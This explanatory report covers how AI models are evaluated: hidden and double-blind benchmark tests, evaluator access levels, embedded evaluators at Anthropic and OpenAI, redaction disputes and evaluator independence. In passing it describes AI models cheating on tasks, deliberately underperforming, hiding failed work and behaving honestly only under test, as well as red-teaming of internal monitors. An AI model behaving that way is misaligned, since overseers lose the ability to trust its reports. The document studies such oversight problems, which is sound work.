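Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported a corrected edition that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected edition has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, the hardest group. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects posts from Epoch AI, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

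The old scores had therefore been too low, the opposite of what contamination would cause. The errors can also help detect contamination, because a model that had memorised the old answer key would tend to repeat its mistakes. If OpenAI's models did this more often than other companies' models, that would be evidence that they had been trained on the answers. The comparison matters because a tempting mistake in the mathematics could lead any model to the same wrong answer.

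OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. QbitAI also reported that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI had commissioned harder problems from Epoch AI as well as the original 300, so its sponsorship matters here too. Astra also has the highest score on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, so privileged access to one benchmark is unlikely to explain its strength, but the size of any such advantage on Tier 4 is unknown. A result on problems that nobody had solved when Astra's training ended would be better evidence of its ability.

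### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation plans on the assumption that some of its questions will leak. Its benchmarks consist of puzzles that a model must solve without having seen the same kind before. *ARC-AGI-2* has public tasks for practice and two hidden sets of 120 tasks each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models through their developers' servers. The fully private set is for a competition in which entrants hand over a self-contained model, so no question has to leave the organiser's control.

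ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* gives the rules for official scores. Developers must agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, and the foundation switches off web search so that a model can't reveal them to other sites. The foundation releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and compares scores on public and semi-private tasks over time. Developers can train models on the public tasks, so if the gap between the scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check stops working once models score near 100% on both, because the gap then closes whether or not anything has leaked.

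The foundation tests each commercial model in a single run that costs at most $10,000. This prevents anyone from publishing the best of many runs, but chance affects a single result more than it would an average. With 120 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

The foundation publishes a result within 30 days of finishing the test, or within 30 days of release if the model was not yet public. Sponsors can't delay publication, so a developer can't suppress a poor result for a model it releases, but no deadline applies to a model it never releases. The foundation also tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback, which limits adaptive overfitting.

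It accepts commercial models only from trusted companies, which it expects to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue. The reasoning is that a company with many paying customers needs a model that works well in general, so it has less reason to overfit one benchmark. Meta is a counterexample, since it entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on Arena.

Smaller teams can have their systems verified if they publish the complete code. The foundation reads the code, runs it on the semi-private tasks and compares the result with the public score. The two scores may differ by up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is very strict for a set of 120 tasks. A system with a true score of 50% on both sets would exceed it about half the time through sampling error in the semi-private score alone, unless the foundation has matched the two sets of tasks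 closely enough to reduce that error.

The foundation accepts donations from AI companies. It discloses all donations, gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks, and requires staff and board members to stay out of decisions about companies in which they have an interest. If it concludes that an entrant has targeted its hidden tasks, it can remove the entrant's scores, announce the removal, and ban the entrant.

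These rules make cheating riskier, but the foundation still can't see what happens to a task on a developer's server. The leading commercial models aren't tested on its most secure set, because their developers would have to hand over the models.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test meant to keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the questions hidden from Google (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) give the technical details in *Double Blind Evals*.

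The test runs in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to see inside. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign statements about itself. Anyone can check the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys at the end.

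Encryption alone would not be enough, because the software inside the enclave could send the questions out. The chip therefore also computes a hash of that software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it. If the program is public, each side can work out what the hash should be and compare. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. The model's owner gathers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the questions and the scoring code.
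2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
3. Both sides ask the enclave for the signed hash and check it.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model or test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its real material over an encrypted connection, with secret parts of the code blacked out.
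6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

The blacked-out code in step 5 is a problem because neither side would want to approve code it can't read. The proposed solution is a list of permitted operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Software checks that the hidden code uses only operations on the list. The evaluator then knows the code can't leak the questions, without learning how the model works. The same check lets the evaluator hide part of its scoring method from the developer.

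The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and AVERI's staff judged the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own unreleased prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined is the non-profit that develops PySyft, the software that managed the exchange.

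The procedure worked with a real commercial model and real secret questions. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. Trask and colleagues publish no scores for Gemini, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

They acknowledge that the evaluators still had to take parts of the system on trust. Part of Google's code for running the model used Google's own operations instead of public ones, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code or check it against the list. Independent parties also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly and confirm its hash. The evaluators relied on a report that Google's own service signed and verified.

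These gaps matter because Google owned the computer, the model and the verification service in the pilot. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the computer's owner, assuming that the owner and the chip's manufacturer don't conspire against them. The enclave protected AVERI's prompts much better than an ordinary Google server would have, where Google could easily read them. But the claim by Isaac and colleagues that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" still depended partly on Google's good conduct. The claim would be much better supported if another cloud company hosted the system, an independent party ran the verification service, and the evaluator could check all the code.

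The seven steps also don't establish that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. In the Llama 4 affair, the tested model differed from the released one. And an enclave can't stop a developer from training a model on AILuminate's public practice prompts before the test.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, so it is not the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many, and connecting several enclaves securely is still future work.

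### TRUCE and the price of less trust

Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, had built a system for this kind of test two years earlier. TRUCE offers five arrangements, which differ in whom the participants must trust:

| Arrangement | Whom or what they must trust |
|---|---|
| The evaluator sends questions to the developer's server | The developer |
| The test's owner downloads an open model and runs it | The test's owner |
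| A third party receives both the model and the test | The third party |
| Both sides use a secure enclave | The chip and its software |
| Both sides use secure multi-party computation | The cryptography, and each side to follow the procedure |

In secure multi-party computation, the two sides exchange encrypted messages and calculate the result together. Neither has to send its secrets to a shared machine, so nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer or a cloud company.

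Multi-party computation is very slow, however. Rajore and colleagues tested Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,153 language questions. Each question took 12.3 seconds with multi-party computation, compared with 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 0.053 on a third party's ordinary machine. The whole test would take more than 17 hours with multi-party computation and less than five minutes with either of the other methods. The two sides would also exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data during the longer test. Both would have to know the model's architecture, which leading developers often keep secret. An enclave is more realistic for a large commercial model.

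Rajore and colleagues used only public models and datasets, so their experiments show the overhead of each arrangement but not whether two cautious organisations would agree to use it. Google DeepMind's pilot provides more evidence on that question, while TRUCE does more to ensure question quality because it includes a way to check questions that stay hidden.

### Objections to hidden tests

Errors can remain in a hidden test for a long time. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and reported errors in it eighteen months later. When a benchmark is public, any user can report an answer they think is wrong.

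TRUCE's solution is a random inspection. The owner first gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to every question and answer, which works like a locked box whose contents nobody can change. The auditor picks some boxes at random and receives the keys to those alone. If a share q of the questions is sound, the chance that an inspection of k questions finds no fault is

qᵏ

If 5% of a test's questions are flawed, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them. When more of the questions are flawed, a much smaller sample is enough. If a third of FrontierMath's problems had fatal errors, a random sample of ten would have had a 98% chance of including at least one of them.

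An owner could still show the auditor a good test and use a worse one on the models. To prevent this, the enclave can check that the questions it receives match the commitment that the auditor saw. However, each question the auditor inspects is revealed to one more person. The auditor must also be able to recognise a fault, and when problems take a specialist days, even ten inspections are a lot of work.

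A second complaint is that the owner of a hidden test may have a commercial conflict of interest. Scale AI runs SEAL and also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues worry that data sold to a client could resemble the hidden questions and give that client an advantage outsiders couldn't see, though they don't describe a known case. They recommend publishing the test's design and funding, which lets others see the conflict but doesn't remove it. It is better to have a public body with no product of its own run the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face recognition systems on images that it keeps from the vendors, often even after the test is over. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* now offers tests on hidden data for AI models more broadly, though developers take part voluntarily.

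Scores also leak information, since a developer that tests many versions learns which changes help, and several developers could learn more by pooling their results. But this leak is slow compared with handing over the questions. The answer key to a test of 120 yes-or-no questions contains 120 bits of information. Such a test has only 121 possible scores, so each score reveals less than 7 bits, and even a perfect strategy would need at least 18 scores to recover the key. An organiser can slow the leak further by limiting the number of tests, by reporting only clear improvements, as the Ladder algorithm does, or by replacing the questions. In a double-blind test, the two sides can also agree that only the evaluator receives the result.

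The first objection becomes more serious when organisers replace questions often, because each new set needs checking and there is less time to do it. AI models can speed up the checking, as they did for FrontierMath. But an organiser who uses a commercial model for this has to send the questions to the model's developer again, this time probably with the answers.

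## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Hidden tests keep an evaluator's questions from the developer, but the developer also keeps information from the evaluator. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot check many of the claims in its system card. How much an outside evaluation adds depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see and publish.

### Levels of access

Any customer can send requests to a finished product and read the answers. Each further kind of access lets an evaluator test a claim it would otherwise have to accept.

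| What the evaluator can use | A claim it can test |
|---|---|
| The finished product | Customers can't easily get dangerous help |
| The model without safeguards, and the means to train it further | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| The model's full written reasoning | A low score isn't deliberate underperformance |
| Checkpoints and training data | Training didn't reward deception |
| Monitoring systems and records of internal use | Models behave well inside the company, and monitors would catch them if they didn't |
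| Staff and internal documents | The developer hasn't left out important evidence |

If anyone can download a model, an evaluator can retrain it and try to remove its safeguards without the developer's permission. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its assessments, marks its tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as done without company involvement. An evaluator still can't tell from a downloaded model what its training rewarded or how the developer's staff use it. With a closed commercial model, the evaluator needs the developer's permission for everything beyond the first row of the table.

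OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had AI models review this reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also turned up many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. However, an evaluator has to rely on the developer's candour unless it can compare such answers with internal documents or ask other employees.

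Some safeguards exist only inside the company, such as the monitors developers use to watch the agents that work for their own staff. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitors, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.

Access to documents and staff matters most when the developer's claim is an argument rather than a score. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Some of that material came from an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review, answers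 to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report. An evaluator that depends on a developer for confidential material can evidently still publish an unfavourable verdict.

More access doesn't automatically produce better evidence. An afternoon of trying to trick a product into giving dangerous help might show whether customers can do so, which a month of reading internal documents won't. OpenAI sensibly advises readers of evaluation reports to look for a statement of the claim the test set-up was designed to examine.

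### Why the finished model is not enough

Apollo Research is using several kinds of access in its work at OpenAI, where it is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developer. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
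3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An evaluator with only the finished model can test the second claim and part of the fourth. Testing the first requires checkpoints and training records. Suppose a model learned halfway through training that hiding a failed task earned a reward, and later learned to be honest whenever a situation looked like a test. The finished model would pass an honesty test, but so would a model that had become honest in general, and the evaluator could not tell which had happened. A series of checkpoints would show when the hiding appeared and how it disappeared, and the training data would show what the model was learning at the time.

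An evaluator who arrives just before release also comes too late to influence much. Fixing a fault in the training may take months, and the developer has probably already chosen a launch date. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, began in a test inside OpenAI.

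An inspection that starts only when a developer prepares a release would miss any model the company keeps for internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic's staff were already using the company's most capable internal model in their work.

Evaluators need to see both the checkpoints and the model that people will use, because later training can add abilities as well as remove faults. When METR, then called ARC Evals, examined GPT-4 in 2023, it said that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version, and that METR would need to train the model further itself.

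### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to internal material, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic announced terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

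The table compares three of these five arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Covert subversion and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models with their reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documentation |
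| Talks with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else | Approved researchers |
| Redactions | Narrow categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | It can dispute redactions publicly without revealing the content | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | It can report which access requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

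Anthropic limits redactions to categories fixed in advance, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. OpenAI, by contrast, can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this rule, read broadly, would cover most of the evidence in a report. Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI can't request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, but the evidence for such a finding will often be confidential, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove it on that ground.

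Apollo also agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or, for instance, a log showing the gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm the claim, Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule stops an evaluator from publishing rumours as findings, but it also lets the company control whether testimony that no record supports is published, and that may be the testimony an outsider most needs.

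The rule about unapproved employees could discourage them from coming forward. An employee who wants to warn Apollo about a manager's decision must accept that OpenAI will know about the conversation before it can lead to anything. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic staff may treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. That doesn't guarantee confidentiality, but it lets an evaluator follow up a remark over lunch.

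Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full report without redactions, so a few people with formal responsibility for safety will see a version that OpenAI's managers haven't edited, although they belong to the organisation under review.

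Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars it from publishing any results about such models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. If that model lied to its users twice as often as the released ones, Transluce could not mention it in the public report.

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, using a sample of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and testing, and reports from the monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, so it can pursue a surprising result without asking OpenAI to change the assignment. In November, there was only preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine the monitors themselves.

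Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will analyse the internals of models during training to help OpenAI find and correct faults. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an independent evaluation of them.

### The fight over editorial control

The terms that evaluators obtained in autumn 2026 resulted from a dispute about publication. Amodei said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic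 had apparently softened its position in some of its talks.

Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that the evaluators it already worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports until the two sides had got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It routinely redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

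These replies are consistent with much of what Reuters described. A company that doesn't approve the whole text can still remove the paragraph on which a conclusion depends. Reuters also saw a contract, of a type already in use, that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer can decide under such a contract that the facts supporting a finding are confidential, it doesn't need a formal veto over the finding.

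Anthropic eventually settled on three tiers of access. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third, held by METR, adds employee-like access and has similar publication rights. Amodei's promise about editorial control therefore holds only for the second and third tiers.

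SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. Anthropic's release decisions have depended heavily on expert opinion about these weapons, so an outside opinion would be especially useful, but SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Caution is reasonable because a detailed account of what a model gets right about weapons could help someone build one. That would justify removing dangerous passages, but it doesn't require a right to approve SecureBio's conclusion. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

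### Altman's September pledge

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, but critics said the November agreements offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argued that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

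In October METR proposed that independent researchers should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's actual assessment would be "less expansive" than this proposal. The article also objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. Mother Jones isn't neutral, because its parent company has sued OpenAI, but its main factual point doesn't depend on its judgement. Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, explicitly says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

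OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they can use a set procedure to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models most important for the safety claims under review.

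Even if all of that is true, the pledge may not have been kept. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable case for starting small, and Transluce expects a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, though the two sides haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but notes that OpenAI tied them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. If the 2027 agreements still require approved employees and exclude internal messages, it will be hard to explain the restrictions as early problems of a pilot.

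### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already carried out a large study, under an older agreement, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

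Anthropic gave METR extensive access. METR's list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, measures of how efficiently the company trained its models, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about the question met METR often and helped collect and analyse the data. The interviews excluded especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

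METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved on the company's capability index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

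The 1.9-times speed-up includes all causes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible, and that it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. METR considered the 80% very uncertain. If it is right, AI alone would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. That would be a speed-up of around 1.7 times, even further below the doubling that Anthropic looks for. However, METR also found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

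In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, which would have suggested a far larger effect. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain doesn't equal the company's. If AI made a third of the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

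METR's estimate could be too high. The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also prove too low if automation spreads to more research tasks. METR saw no significant obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study as it received more detailed information.

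Access to unreleased models changed the result. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. The comparison with Anthropic's risk assessment is more informative. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had lowered its confidence in that view because its tests were becoming saturated. METR read the public and private versions of the assessment, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

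Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the redacted material, and they did depend on it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, particularly since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

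Redaction sometimes leaves more of the evidence intact. In spring 2026 METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers know whether they are seeing roughly the evidence that persuaded the evaluator, and readers of the November study did not see that much of the evidence.

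### The case for secrecy

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument because METR was already worried about the speed of AI development. If Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, a public explanation could lead every rival to adopt it within months.

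Leaks are also a realistic concern. An evaluator with staff at several companies may learn the secrets of each. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR for this reason, but says it will generally try to share such details when a question requires them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a small non-profit that holds the plans of several leading AI companies is an attractive target.

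The precautions have drawbacks. METR separates its team at Anthropic from its other staff, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on different projects can't see the team's work. This limits leaks without restricting what the team can examine. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators had also discussed having the developer's employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Interviews would be much less likely to be frank with an observer present. The ban would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to notice that two companies share a fault.

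The case for secrecy is stronger for some facts than for others. The method behind a faster training run is valuable to a rival, but the fact that a monitor failed for a week, or that a model lied in 5% of its reports, usually isn't. Evaluators can also publish a conclusion with its uncertainty and omit the technical cause. A company with a blanket right to redact non-public information can withhold any of these facts, whereas a company limited to a list of narrow categories has to show that a particular fact belongs to one of them. Anthropic's October terms are better in this respect than those of the earlier study, but they have yet to be properly tested, for example by a damaging finding that rests on evidence the company would prefer to keep private.

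Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the bank examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners also see much that they never publish, and the public accepts this partly because they work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such power. When evidence is too sensitive to publish, the natural alternative is to give it to a public body that can act on it, and Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena METR's full report.

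### What the European Union can demand

In the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act already allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the documents it has requested from a company are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including access to source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines.

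Unlike an embedded evaluator, the Commission doesn't need to negotiate the scope of its work with the company or let the company approve its experts. But Article 92 grants access to a model, and doesn't mention working in the company's office, reading internal messages or talking to the employees who seem to know most. It is also doubtful how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, because its duties for general-purpose models apply once a company puts a model on the EU market. Officials must also protect trade secrets, so the Commission could gather good evidence in an investigation but publish little of it.

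The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to have qualified independent evaluators test them for systemic risks, as well as testing the models themselves. Developers can skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The Code also asks developers to give outside evaluators free access after a model's release to its most capable versions, its reasoning where available, and a version with minimal safeguards. It limits how long a developer can delay publication of the evaluators' findings, normally to 30 business days.

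That is enough access to test what a model can do and whether it is underperforming on purpose. An evaluator would still need checkpoints and training data to find out what the training rewarded. The developer can decline to share these, and it also selects the evaluators.

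## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A developer that selects its own evaluators can pick those it expects to be lenient, and evaluators who hope for more work know this. Their findings can therefore shift in the developer's favour even if nobody gives an order or lies.

### Pressure without orders

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects a 90% chance of another contract after a favourable report, but only 60% after an unfavourable one. An unfavourable report then costs it $600,000 on average, even if the developer has never mentioned renewal. Few evaluators would hide a clear danger for that money, but many results are ambiguous, and an evaluator can easily call a worrying one inconclusive.

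An evaluator may unknowingly favor the developer that pays it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argued that unconscious bias spoils more audits than corruption does, because people who would benefit from a conclusion find the evidence for it more convincing. If they are right, hiring honest staff is not enough to prevent biased evaluations.

An evaluator that takes no fees may still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, and the developer can stop inviting it without giving a reason. The prospect of a job at an AI company is another temptation, since these companies can usually pay more than the non-profits that evaluate them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that evaluators recruited from AI companies may still own company shares that they often can't sell for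 some time.

The developer's choice of evaluator can distort the outcome even if every evaluator is honest and unbiased. Suppose four evaluators would each have an independent 30% chance of clearing a borderline model. If the developer could consult all four privately and publish only one report, it would have a 76% chance of getting a favourable one. Publishing the best of many test runs inflates scores in the same way. A developer wouldn't need to try all four each time, because it would soon learn which evaluators are strict.

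The people an evaluator needs to talk to can also come under pressure. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who believe Balesni will be more careful around evaluators even if he is wrong.

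### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others they made four changes:

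1. A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the repeat checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. The false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

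Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The old reports were therefore false mainly because of how the auditors were hired and paid, so replacing the auditors with more honest people would have been a much less reliable remedy.

The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. If emissions were normally distributed, a cut of that size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. People living nearby would notice this improvement rather than the change in the reports, though it was modest by comparison.

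The experiment introduced the four changes together, so its results can't show how much of the effect would remain if a government adopted only one of them, such as the central pool. Gujarat introduced random assignment across the state in 2015.

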